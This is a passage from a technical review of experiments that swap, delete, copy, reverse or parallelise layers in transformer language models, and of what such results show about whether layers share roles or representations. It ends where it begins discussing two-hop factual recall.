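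The models' histories differ too. Zhao and colleagues' BERT had already learned its task before they shuffled its layers, so the second round of fine-tuning only had to restore that ability. Tamkin and colleagues' BERT had to learn the task with its layers already out of order, and from about an eighth as much data (5,000 examples compared with 39,271). The number of weight updates can't explain the difference in results, since Tamkin and colleagues' settings give 1,875 updates, close to the upper limit that Zhao and colleagues report. Neither study varied the model's history and the amount of data separately, so we can't tell which matters more.

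### Swapping and deleting single layers in language models

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the test to models that predict the next token. They deleted each layer in turn and swapped each neighbouring pair of layers in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They ran each altered model, without retraining it, on a million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of texts. They measured the KL divergence of its predictions from the original model's and how often the two models had the same most probable next token.

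Models with one layer deleted or two layers swapped kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. Results on three standard benchmarks varied with depth in much the same way.

The range doesn't hold for the first layer. Deleting it or swapping it with the second was catastrophic in every model, and the predictions spread over many tokens rather than collapsing onto one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models' predictions largely stayed the same.

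Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, converting each token's vector into the form the other layers use. Without it, they would receive a kind of input they never had in training.

They also compared what each component writes before and after a swap in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, two models of similar size. Components mostly kept writing similar vectors in their new positions. In the first half of the model, an MLP moved one place earlier also wrote vectors similar to those the displaced MLP had written there. This similarity dropped sharply about halfway through the model. MLPs in the second half kept writing much the same vectors after a swap, but these were nearly perpendicular to what their neighbours wrote.

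In the second half of GPT-2 XL, neighbouring layers' attention updates became more alike, while in Pythia 1.4B they became nearly perpendicular and changed more when a layer moved. Swapping layers can therefore have a mild effect whether their attention updates are similar or nearly perpendicular.

From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that a language model works in four stages:

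| Stage | Proposed function | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | joins word pieces and nearby tokens into words and names | early heads attend mostly to the last few tokens |
| Feature engineering | builds up features of meaning | a simple classifier can best tell a word's sense from the stream in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | turns features into candidates for the next token | neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
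| Residual sharpening | removes features that no longer help and narrows the prediction | neurons that suppress particular tokens multiply near the end |

The hypothesis that layers work in stages describes average behaviour. Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may go through them differently. The hypothesis would explain why swapping neighbouring layers usually does little harm, since both layers normally belong to the same stage. But such swaps can't test whether layers from different stages could trade places.

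### Rearranging the whole middle of a model

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) went much further than single swaps. It compares a transformer's middle layers to painters on an assembly line. Each painter receives the canvas, adds a few strokes or none, and passes it on. If all the painters understand the same kind of painting, removing one or changing their order should not ruin the canvas.

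Their main models were Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. They first tried skipping single layers of Llama 2 7B and swapping adjacent ones, and measured how well the model predicted the last word of a passage. Performance dropped little except when they changed the first or last few layers, and Lad and colleagues found much the same in their models. Similarity scores between the hidden states also distinguished these outer layers from the middle ones.

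In the main experiments, they changed a group of layers around the centre of the model and left those on either side alone. They widened the group step by step, from a single layer to almost the whole network. For Llama 2 they used five benchmarks, covering science questions, everyday situations, pronouns, word prediction and mathematical word problems. They rescaled each score so that guessing gave 0 and the unaltered model gave 1, and took the median.

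From most to least harmful, the changes rank as follows:

| Change to the middle layers | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | performance quickly falls to guessing |
| Skip them all | gradual decline |
| Run them in parallel and average the results | gradual decline, but steep in mathematics |
| Run them in reverse order | gradual decline, milder than skipping |
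| Run them in random order (average of ten orders) | milder than reversal |
| Run them in parallel three times over | mildest |

In both Llama 2 and BERT, replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer was the worst change by far, and running them in parallel three times was the best. Copying was worse than skipping even though it keeps the number of layers the same. To investigate this, Sun and colleagues compared the hidden states in Llama 2 after changing five middle layers. When those layers were skipped, the similarities between depths followed the same pattern as in the full model, but when they were replaced with copies, the stream moved further and further from its earlier states.

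Reversal may do more harm than shuffling because it puts every pair of middle layers in the wrong order, while a random order keeps half of the pairs in the trained order on average. Sun and colleagues suggest this explanation, and it matches the smooth relation between error and Kendall's tau in Veit and colleagues' ResNet.

The parallel version has a complication that the ranking hides. If $M$ layers all read the same stream $x$ and the model averages their outputs, the result is

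$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} F_k(x).$$

Each layer's update is therefore only $1/M$ of its usual size. With eleven layers in parallel, each update shrinks by more than 90%. So the test both stops the layers from reading each other's updates and shrinks those updates.

Feeding the result back through the same parallel layers adds more updates, which should partly make up for the averaging. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, except when they ran nearly the whole network in parallel. We would expect this if the passes mainly restore the size of the updates. They suggest instead that a layer may have nothing to add until another layer has written the information it uses. Summing the updates instead of averaging them would help distinguish the two explanations.

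The BERT results also need a caveat, because the standard procedure includes fine-tuning, so the model could adapt to its new arrangement before the test. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with BERT's own weights frozen and only an added output layer trained. The version with repeated parallel passes sometimes did better than the unaltered model, whether or not BERT's weights were frozen.

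Sun and colleagues skipped layers of Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned the model on science questions. Fine-tuning recovered some accuracy if they had skipped fewer than about 30% of the layers, but made the results worse if they had skipped more.

When the larger Llama 2 models, 13B (40 layers) and 70B (80 layers), skipped the same share of layers as the 7B model, their performance fell in much the same way. Mistral 7B, whose architecture closely resembles Llama 2's, responded like Llama 2 to the other changes too. Pythia 6.9B, though about the same size as Mistral 7B and the smallest Llama 2, was less robust, particularly to changes in layer order.

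### Arithmetic and reasoning suffer most

In most of Sun and colleagues' variants, performance fell fastest on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and on ARC, a set of science exam questions. It fell more slowly on tests of common sense and of identifying what a pronoun refers to. When the middle layers ran in parallel, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K.

One answer shows how the model went wrong. The problem asks for the total cost of three pairs each of shorts, trousers and shoes at \$16.50, \$22.50 and \$42. With a few middle layers in parallel, Llama 2 7B still chose the right calculations but got the results wrong:

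| Calculation | Unaltered model | Layers in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 16.50 | 49.50 | 50.50 |
| 3 × 22.50 | 67.50 | 70.50 |
| 3 × 42 | 126 | 142 |
| Sum | 243 | 192.50 |

Even the final addition was wrong, because the altered model's own three products add up to 263. The model kept the structure of the problem but could no longer calculate reliably. This single example doesn't show how common such errors are.

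Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning involves steps that must happen in a certain order within one forward pass. When a model multiplies 3 by 42, for example, a later layer might need a partial result from an earlier one. To recognise a plausible continuation of a story, the model might instead combine many hints in any order.

The format of the tests could also account for part of the difference. A GSM8K answer consists of many tokens, and one wrong digit can spoil it. If a change to the layers leads to a fatal error at 2% of tokens, the chance of completing a 50-token answer without one is

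$$0.98^{50} \approx 36\%.$$

A multiple-choice test only requires the model to rate the right option above the others, so the model can make many small errors and still answer correctly. This can't be the whole explanation, because ARC is a multiple-choice test and its scores also fell steeply. A fairer comparison would use arithmetic questions with one-token answers.

### Skipping layers in larger models

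Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, focused on mathematics because of this sensitivity. They studied Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion. They skipped one layer at a time, rather than swapping layers, and measured how much the later layers' updates changed.

First they ran a prompt normally and recorded the stream. Then they ran it again without layer $s$, which gave an altered stream $\bar{x}$. For each later layer $l$, they calculated

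$$\frac{\|F_l(x_{l-1}) - F_l(\bar{x}_{l-1})\|}{\|F_l(x_{l-1})\|}.$$

A value of 0 means that layer $l$ writes the same update without layer $s$, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the update. Taking the highest value over all tokens and prompts allows rare dependences to show up.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers wrote, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. Yet the second-half layers affected the model's final probabilities about as much as the others did. Most of them therefore contribute to the prediction without much affecting each other.

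Csordás and colleagues also skipped a layer only at the earlier tokens of a text, to separate its effect on later predictions from its effect on the current one. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on the later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. So later tokens seem to use results mainly from the first half.

Other measurements changed at about the same depth. The layers' updates became much smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers. The updates pointed partly against the stream in much of the first half and partly along it after the midpoint. Csordás and colleagues interpret this change in direction as a shift from erasing features to strengthening them, but warn that superposition makes this interpretation uncertain. The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the model's final prediction at about this depth.

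They also removed a layer's update from the input of one later layer at a time, without letting the change spread through the rest of the network. This tests the direct path between two layers, which virtual weights describe only in theory. In a few pairs, some of them far apart, the later layer depended strongly on the earlier one. These pairs are exceptions to the layers' general independence, and a model could lose a specific ability if a rearrangement broke one of these connections.

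Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder problems use more layers, as might be expected if mathematics needs many steps in sequence. They compared mathematics problems of different difficulty and factual questions that require different numbers of steps, with 20 examples at each level. The average depth of the layers that mattered stayed about the same. Arithmetic can therefore be sensitive to rearranging the layers even if harder problems don't use deeper ones.

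Results were similar for the smaller Llama model and the 405B one, and Qwen 3 8B and 14B showed a weaker form of the same pattern. Qwen 3 32B was different, because its early layers hardly used what other layers had written at previous tokens. It began to combine information across tokens around layer 40, mostly in a single layer, and from then on the outputs of all the earlier layers mattered. Skipping a layer can therefore have quite different effects in two models of similar design.

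Most of these figures come from only ten GSM8K problems per model. Taking the maximum also means that one unusual token can make a layer look important. The strong effects in the first half are therefore less certain, but the weak effects in the second half are more convincing, because no token in those prompts showed a large effect there.

A follow-up, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), examined Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models again made limited use of their later layers, regardless of size, training or task. The study measured this with the logit lens and cosine similarity, so it doesn't show how these models respond to reordered layers.

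### Newer tests of reordering

*Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) tested shuffling, deleting, merging and running in parallel every contiguous stretch of layers in a language model. Shuffling early layers or the last two significantly raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, while shuffling stretches in between raised it less. In a 32-layer model, running layers 17 to 27 in parallel raised perplexity by 3.1 points and reduced the number of sequential steps to 23. Running layers in parallel worked better with successive pairs than with groups of three.

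Swapping blocks of layers does more harm than swapping single layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) compared ordinary models with "depth-grown" ones, which start training with fewer layers and gain more along the way. It tested them on word prediction and a small reasoning task that requires keeping track of variables. Swapping single layers did little harm to either kind, except at the input. Swapping longer blocks, with the order within each block kept, soon made the ordinary models deteriorate, and they did no better than guessing when the blocks were eight layers long and came from the middle.

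The depth-grown models lost relatively little performance when blocks of up to four layers were swapped, and stayed above chance with blocks of eight. Models can therefore respond similarly to swaps of single layers but very differently to swaps of larger blocks. How a model's layers were added during training affects how much their order matters, even when the finished architecture is a standard stack.

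The order seems to matter more in some models for tabular data, which predict a missing column of a table. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) kept all the layers of such models and changed only their order, on 60 datasets:

| Order of layers | Average accuracy | Datasets on which the trained order did better |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.806 | – |
| Shuffled | 0.650 | 58 of 60 |
| Reversed | 0.682 | 56 of 60 |

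Here, reversing layers did slightly less harm than shuffling them, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found in Llama 2. The damage therefore can't depend only on how many pairs of layers are out of order.

All these experiments impose a new order on a model trained with a fixed one. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to choose the order of its layers for each input. It was competitive with the baseline models they trained on text, and it used different orders for different languages and scripts. On sudoku and maze puzzles, different orders corresponded to different solution methods, and the researchers could make the model use a particular method by imposing its order. This shows that layers can learn to work in several orders, but the layers of Llama 2 and GPT-2 were not trained to do so.

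### Which sizes remain untested

Published tests of skipping layers have used much larger models than tests of reordering them. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in a model with 405 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues skipped groups of layers in one with 70 billion. The largest model in which Lad and colleagues swapped layers had 6.9 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues reversed and shuffled layers only in models with about 7 billion or fewer. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) extended swaps to two models with 8 billion parameters.

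There appears to be no public test of swapped or shuffled layers in a standard language model much larger than that. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 405B would be natural candidates, since their weights are available and researchers have already tested deleting layers in both. Only the developers of the leading commercial models have the weights needed to run such a test on them.

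## Does surviving a swap show that two layers are interchangeable?

Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of a language model usually does little harm, and less than deleting one of them. This doesn't show that the two layers do the same job, because a swap keeps both layers and would also be harmless if they did different jobs that don't depend on each other. The layers could then run in either order, but a second copy of one couldn't replace the other.

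### What each change does to the stream

Let $x$ again be the stream that reaches two neighbouring layers, and $F_1$ and $F_2$ their updates. Subtracting the stream after a swap, $x + F_2(x) + F_1(x + F_2(x))$, from the stream in the trained order, $x + F_1(x) + F_2(x + F_1(x))$, and grouping the terms by layer gives

$$\underbrace{\big[F_2(x + F_1(x)) - F_2(x)\big]}_{R_2} \;-\; \underbrace{\big[F_1(x + F_2(x)) - F_1(x)\big]}_{R_1}.$$

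The reaction $R_2$ is the change in layer 2's update caused by running layer 1 first, and $R_1$ is the change in layer 1's update caused by running layer 2 first. $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$, the updates each layer would make without the other's, cancel out, however large or different they are. So a swap tests only how each layer's update depends on the other's.

Now replace layer 2 with a copy of layer 1. The copy receives the same stream as layer 2 did, $x_1 = x + F_1(x)$, so the change is

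$$F_2(x_1) - F_1(x_1),$$

the difference between the two functions on one input. Replacing layer 1 with a copy of layer 2 instead changes the stream by $F_1(x) - F_2(x)$, plus layer 2's reaction to that difference. The two directions can therefore do different amounts of damage.

Deleting layer 2 removes its whole update, $F_2(x_1)$. Deleting layer 1 removes $F_1(x) + R_2$, because it also removes the part of layer 2's update that was computed from layer 1's. So deletion tests how much an update matters, regardless of whether another layer could have written it.

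### Three pairs of layers

Three small examples show how the tests can disagree. The stream has three numbers and starts as (2, 0, 0).

- **Unrelated constants.** Layer 1 adds (0, 1, 0) to every stream, and layer 2 adds (0, 0, 1).
- **Writer and reader.** Layer 1 adds the first number to the second place, and layer 2 adds the second number to the third place.
- **Identical layers.** Each layer adds half of the first number to the first place.

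| Pair | Trained order | Swap | Copy of layer 1 in place of layer 2 | Layer 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated constants | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Writer and reader | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 4, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Identical layers | (4.5, 0, 0) | (4.5, 0, 0) | (4.5, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |

The constants survive a swap even though the layers have nothing in common. Swapping the writer and reader does exactly as much damage as deleting the reader, because the reader then runs first and reads a zero. The identical layers survive both the swap and the replacement, but deleting one still loses an update.

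The identical layers do react to each other. Layer 2 adds 1.5 after layer 1 has run and would have added only 1 before it, so $R_2$ is 0.5. $R_1$ is also 0.5, so the two reactions cancel. Layers with different functions can cancel in the same way. Suppose one layer increases every number in the stream by 50%, and the other increases only the first number, by 10%. Each reaction is then 5% of the first number. More generally, if the updates are linear, $Ax$ and $Bx$, the swap changes the stream by $(BA - AB)\,x$, which is zero whenever the matrices commute.

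A harmless swap therefore means either that neither layer reacts to the other's update or that their reactions cancel. We can tell these cases apart by running both layers on $x$ in parallel and adding their updates, which changes the stream by $R_2$ alone. *CQIL* (2024) uses a closely related test, giving a layer the input of an earlier layer and measuring how much performance drops. Its purpose is to find layers that can run at the same time, so that the model responds faster. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* found that long stretches of a model can run as parallel pairs with only a minor loss in prediction quality. Cancellation can't explain that result, so the second layer of each of those pairs seems to depend little on the first.

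### Swap and replacement scores in finished models

Garcia's *No Free Swap*, a preprint by an independent researcher, compares swaps and replacements on the same models. The swap score is the average KL divergence between the original and the swapped model's predictions. For the replacement score, Garcia copies each layer of a pair over the other in turn and takes the higher of the two average divergences.

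Garcia treats a score below 0.05 nats as strong similarity and a score from 0.05 to 0.10 as conditional similarity. These thresholds are the author's own choice. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, a shift to 65% and 35% has a KL divergence of about 0.05, and a shift to 71% and 29% has one of about 0.10.

| Model | Pairs tested | Lowest replacement score | Replacement scores below 0.10 | Lowest swap score | Swap scores below 0.10 |
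|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 neighbouring | 0.036 | 22 | about 0.036 | – |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66, up to three layers apart | 0.096 | 3 | 0.023 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 neighbouring | 0.005 | 27 | 0.001 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 102, up to three layers apart | 0.171 | 0 | 0.056 | 18 |

All 27 Llama pairs that pass the replacement test even score below 0.05. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, many neighbouring layers pass the swap test but none pass the replacement test. Its best swap, between layers 25 and 26 (Garcia counts from 0), scores 0.056, while replacement for the same pair scores 0.334. The unrelated constants show the same pattern, though we can't tell from the scores whether the layers work in a similar way.

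Swaps are mild only between nearby layers. In Qwen3-8B, swap scores averaged 0.37 times the replacement scores for neighbouring layers, 0.79 times for layers two apart and 0.96 times for layers three apart. (A second calculation in the preprint gives 0.49, 0.87 and 0.98.) This is plausible, because swapping layers that are further apart also changes the input of every layer in between.

The exact figures may not be reliable. Garcia reports that the first pair in GPT-2 Medium was the only neighbouring pair above 0.10, but the preprint also puts every pair that includes the last layer above 2.0, so at most 21 of the 23 neighbouring pairs can have passed. The prompts also affect the scores. When Garcia tested Qwen3-8B with more and longer prompts, its lowest swap score rose from 0.018 to 0.056. Llama's scores come from fewer and shorter prompts than Qwen's final ones, so part of the difference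 between the models may come from the test, though this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 0.005 and 0.171.

Keeping the worse direction also raises the replacement scores. Garcia calls this choice conservative, but it makes the gap between replacement and swap look larger. In Qwen3-8B, the average replacement score for neighbours was 1.13 with the worse direction, 0.75 with the mean of both and 0.37 with the better one. But for a typical pair, the worse direction scored about 1.5 times as high as the better one. Replacement scores for neighbours in the middle of the model were on average 4.8 times the swap scores, so the choice probably accounts for only part of the gap.

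It is unknown why replacement harms Qwen3-8B so much more than Llama-3.1-8B. Both models use rotary position signals, and when Garcia switched these off in Qwen for 12 neighbouring pairs, the gap remained. More training doesn't simply make layers more alike either, since Qwen3-8B was trained on more than twice as many tokens as Llama-3.1-8B.

### A copy compared with a gap

A low replacement score doesn't prove that two layers do the same job either. The update may matter so little that almost anything could take its place. We can check this by comparing replacement with deletion. If the two updates have the same length and a cosine similarity of $c$, then

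$$\|F_2(x_1) - F_1(x_1)\| = \sqrt{2 - 2c}\;\|F_2(x_1)\|.$$

Deletion changes the stream by $\|F_2(x_1)\|$, so replacement changes it less only if $c$ is above 0.5. If the updates are perpendicular, replacement changes the stream by about 41% more than deletion, because it removes the original update and also adds a different one.

Garcia's results allow this comparison for layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, the pair with the lowest replacement score. It uses perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 12 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. GPT-2 Medium scored 19.19 on a set of Wikipedia articles:

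| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 19.19 |
| Delete layer 5 | 20.17 |
| Replace layer 4 with a copy of layer 5 | 20.25 |
| Replace layer 5 with a copy of layer 4 | 20.45 |

Replacing layer 5 with a copy of layer 4 did slightly more harm than leaving layer 5 out. If the two layers had the same role, the copy would have done no harm. The low replacement score for this pair therefore seems to reflect how little a single update matters rather than a shared role. Sun and colleagues also found that copies did more harm than skipping.

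Averaging the two layers' weights is a much less useful test. When Garcia put the average of layers 4 and 5 in both places, the KL divergence was 1.85, about 51 times the pair's replacement score. But the order of neurons within an MLP is arbitrary, so two layers that compute exactly the same function could fail this test because averaging could mix unrelated neurons.

### Using the scores to remove layers

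Garcia also used the scores to decide which layers to remove from two models with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the rise in perplexity when swap scores, replacement scores or chance determined the choice:

| Choice based on | Qwen3-8B, 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap scores | 2.5% | 10.2% | 45.4% | 9.2% | 40.3% | 85.0% |
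| Replacement scores | 11.2% | 48.1% | 116.5% | 9.2% | 39.1% | 84.7% |
| Chance | 6.6% | 17.2% | – | 20.2% | 40.4% | 142.1% |

On Qwen3-8B, the replacement scores led to worse choices than chance. This can happen because the scores come from a model in which two layers still run. As the identical layers in the earlier example show, a copy can perfectly replace a layer the model needs.

A good swap score doesn't mean a layer can be safely removed either, since removing one of the constants loses that constant entirely. Garcia argues that if neighbouring layers barely affect each other, their updates simply add up, and removing the weaker layer loses no more than its own update. This limits the indirect damage but not the direct loss. Garcia accepts that the argument offers no guarantee and relies on the measured results instead.

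Those results support swap scores less clearly than the gap between 10.2% and 48.1% suggests. The 10.2% comes from a version of the method that chose only among layers 15 to 21. The standard version, which never removes two neighbouring layers, raised perplexity by 15.3%, not far below the 17.2% for chance. The replacement scores were used without that restriction, and picked layers 28, 31 and 32. On Llama, removing three layers raised perplexity by about 40% whichever method was used.

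In another of Garcia's tests, on pairs of Qwen3-8B layers, replacement scores tracked the damage from removing layers better than swap scores did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62 respectively. The test used only 24 prompts for the scores and 10 text samples for the removals. The scores therefore give some indication of which layers can be removed with little damage, but the removal results don't establish that swaps identify layers with the same role.

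### Small updates make swaps mild

If each update is small compared with the stream, a layer receives nearly the same input whether or not its neighbour has run. For example, adding an update that is a tenth as long as the stream and perpendicular to it turns the stream by less than 6 degrees. *CQIL* found that the inputs to successive layers of LLaMA models were more similar at greater depth and in larger models. It attributes the trend with depth to the stream accumulating earlier updates, which makes each new update a smaller part of the whole.

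Small updates help a swap more than the other changes. For a small $F_1(x)$, layer 2's reaction is approximately

$$R_2 \approx J_2\,F_1(x),$$

where $J_2$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F_2$. If all updates shrink to a tenth of their size, so do their derivatives. Deletion and replacement then change the stream a tenth as much, but a swap changes it only a hundredth as much. Garcia makes a similar comparison, with the size of the derivatives separating the effect of a swap from that of a replacement.

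KL divergence exaggerates the difference further because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the change in the logits. If one score is 4.8 times another, the change in the logits is only about 2.2 times as large.

Swaps can look much milder than replacements simply because the model works in small steps. Garcia objects that a purely mechanical effect should appear in every model, but replacement and swap scores are about equal in GPT-2 Medium. So small steps aren't the whole explanation, though they could matter more in some models than in others.

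Small updates don't guarantee a mild swap either. If the writer-and-reader example has a fourth number, 100, the stream starts as (2, 0, 0, 100). The writer's update is then 2% as long as the stream, but the swap still removes everything the reader would have written. A mild swap therefore suggests that the neighbour's update doesn't lie along directions the layer is sensitive to.

Garcia estimated the largest factor by which a layer can scale a small change in its input when computing its update. In GPT-2 Medium, this factor averaged about 18 for the first layer, between 1.1 and 1.5 for layers 4 to 11, and below 1 for layers 14 to 22. In Pythia-410M, it rose to about 12 at the last layer. The factor is for the direction of input change with the strongest effect, so even a layer with a high factor can be unaffected by its neighbour's update.

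The skip connection carries every change forward, so a low value of this factor only limits how much damage the next layer can add or cancel. Garcia suggests that damage dies out in GPT-2 because the factor is low in its later layers, but that doesn't follow.

The same caution applies to single heads. Garcia took five similar pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium and replaced one head at a time with the same-numbered head in the other layer. All 80 replacements scored below 0.005, which Garcia interprets as similarity spread evenly across the heads. But the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 14 in layer 4 has no particular connection to head 14 in layer 5. A more likely explanation is that most single heads contribute little to the average prediction.

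### Later layers can compensate

The formulas above describe the stream immediately after the two layers, but researchers usually measure predictions at the end of the model. A small KL divergence can therefore also mean that later layers compensated for the swap.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in language models recalling facts. When they disabled one attention layer, another compensated by contributing more to the answer. They also found late MLPs that normally push down the most probable token but can push it down less when something earlier has weakened it, which reduces the damage. Self-repair doesn't depend on random deletions during training, because it also occurred in models trained without them.

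The running sum gives a way to measure self-repair. Suppose a head adds 2 directly to the correct token's logit, but the logit falls by only 0.5 when researchers disable the head. The rest of the model must have made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this difference for individual heads on a million tokens of ordinary text in Pythia-1B, and in models of other sizes and families. For each head, it looked at the 2% of tokens to which the head contributed most. The models compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but imperfectly.

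Compensation occurred even when the disabled head was in the last layer, where no attention or MLP layer follows and only the final normalisation remains. If disabling a head makes the residual stream vector shorter, normalisation divides the other contributions by a smaller number, which makes them larger. Some of the compensation therefore doesn't require any other head or MLP layer to change its output.

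Neither study tested swaps, so we don't know how much swap damage models repair. Two results already described suggest that repair isn't the main reason swaps are mild. Lad and colleagues found that components mostly kept writing similar vectors after a swap, so the swap caused limited damage to begin with. Some damage is still possible, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 differ by 45% of that length.

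Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed what later layers wrote, although it did change the predictions. A later layer can compensate for the skipped one only by writing something different, so there can't have been much compensation. The layers contribute to the prediction independently, and none is redundant.

Self-repair can follow deletions and replacements as well as swaps, so it could help explain why a model survives all three, but it doesn't explain why swaps often do the least harm.

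### Averages can hide rare failures

Suppose a swap has a KL divergence of 0.01 on 99% of tokens and 3 on the remaining 1%. The average is about 0.04, which Garcia would count as strong similarity, even though the swap drastically changes one prediction in a hundred. A circuit that matters only in rare situations, such as one that carries a digit in a sum, could break without changing the average much.

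Garcia's data contain milder cases. Over 100 prompts, the replacement score for layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium averaged 0.036 but reached 0.25. For layers 4 and 6, it averaged 0.042 but reached 1.00. Layers 4 and 5 looked like the best pair on a varied set of prompts that included code, dialogue and poetry, but layers 1 and 2 looked best on Wikipedia text alone.

Benchmarks can reveal losses that perplexity hides. When Garcia used swap scores to choose a single layer to remove from Qwen3-8B, the choice was layer 17, and removing it raised perplexity by only 2.5%. On 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, accuracy changed as follows:

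| Benchmark | All layers | Without layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predict the last word of a passage) | 66.2% | 49.6% |
| HellaSwag (choose a plausible continuation) | 74.6% | 71.4% |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 80.2% | 77.0% |
| WinoGrande (resolve an ambiguous reference) | 62.8% | 63.0% |

With the layer deleted, the model lost a quarter of its accuracy on LAMBADA and none on WinoGrande. LAMBADA tests predictions that require information from far back in the text. Most tokens in ordinary text are easier to predict, so perplexity gives these harder cases little weight. Swapping the same layer might do less harm, but the result shows that a model can keep a good average score despite a large loss in one ability.

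### What a mild swap shows about types

In a swap, layer 2 receives the stream one update earlier than usual, and layer 1 receives it with one extra update. If each layer still writes nearly the same vector as before the swap, whatever it reads must lie along nearly the same directions on both sides of the neighbouring layer. A swap that changes these vectors little is therefore evidence for a shared code over a distance of one layer, at least for the information these two layers use. This isn't evidence that the layers have the same role, because the formula for a swap's effect doesn't include the difference between $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$.

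Lad and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion. They take the mild effects of swaps as a sign that some operations in the model can run in either order, and call for further experiments. They also suggest that several paths through the model contribute to the same prediction, so the prediction depends less on any one layer.

Sun and colleagues go further and conclude that the middle layers share a representation space. They reject the idea that these layers do the same job, because copies of the centre layer did so badly. Their best argument for a shared space is that running the middle layers in reverse or random order did less damage than skipping them. If a layer couldn't use a stream from the wrong depth, it would write something useless or harmful, and the model would do better without it. Many of the reordered layers must therefore still have written something useful.

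They also cite the similarity of the middle layers' hidden states, but such similarity is weak evidence for a shared code, for the reasons given in an earlier section.

The reordering results are good evidence against one alternative, that each layer translates the whole stream into a new code for the next. If layers did this, reversing a stretch of them would give almost every one an input in a code it couldn't use. The skip connection doesn't prevent such translation, so the results show something about trained models that we couldn't infer from the architecture alone.

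Layers could also survive a swap for two other reasons. First, a layer could write much the same vector whatever it reads, as the constants do, and that vector could help in any position. Second, layers could use separate codes whose directions don't change with depth. When researchers reorder layers 10 to 20, everything that layers 1 to 9 wrote is still in the stream, along the same directions. A layer that mostly reads what those early layers wrote, along a direction no other layer reads, would therefore work in any position from 10 to 20. In the five-number network from an earlier section, the two readers survived a swap even though they read different copies of the same number. Reordering can thus show that codes are stable over depth without showing that different components use the same code.

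An experiment could test the first of these explanations by replacing each middle layer with its average update, which doesn't depend on the input. If a model with reordered layers did better than the model with averaged updates, the reordered layers would have to be using the content of the residual stream from depths they weren't trained on. Testing for private codes would require changing a piece of information along a single direction and checking whether several layers respond.

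## Can a group of layers take its own output as input?

Running a block of layers twice is a harder test than swapping two neighbouring layers, which changes each one's input by only a single update. If layers 10 to 16 run twice in a row, layer 10's second input also contains the updates from all seven layers, including its own. In training, its input contained only what the embedding and layers 1 to 9 had written.

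Let $F(x)$ be the block's total update. One run turns the stream $x$ into $x + F(x)$, and a second run gives

$$x + F(x) + F\big(x + F(x)\big).$$

The second run can succeed without the block reading anything it wrote in the first. The skip connections preserve the inputs from the first run unless the block erased them, so the block may read the same inputs and write much the same update again. To take the computation a step further, the block has to read its own results, so it must encode them the same way as the inputs it reads.

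Take a block that stores a chain of associations, in which A leads to B and B leads to C. The stream has one place for each item and starts at A. The block could store its answer in two ways:

| Where the answer goes | Start | After one run | After two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the input's places, replacing the input | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Into three places of its own | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0) |

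Only the first design reaches C. The second produces B again at double strength, which could still improve a model's predictions if B had been too weak to determine them. A better score after a second run therefore doesn't show that the block used its own output. One could check by running the block once and doubling its update, which gives $x + 2F(x)$. If that helps just as much, the improvement didn't require the block to read its own output.

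### A fact that arrives too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied questions that require two facts in sequence, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must first find John Lennon and then his spouse, Yoko Ono.

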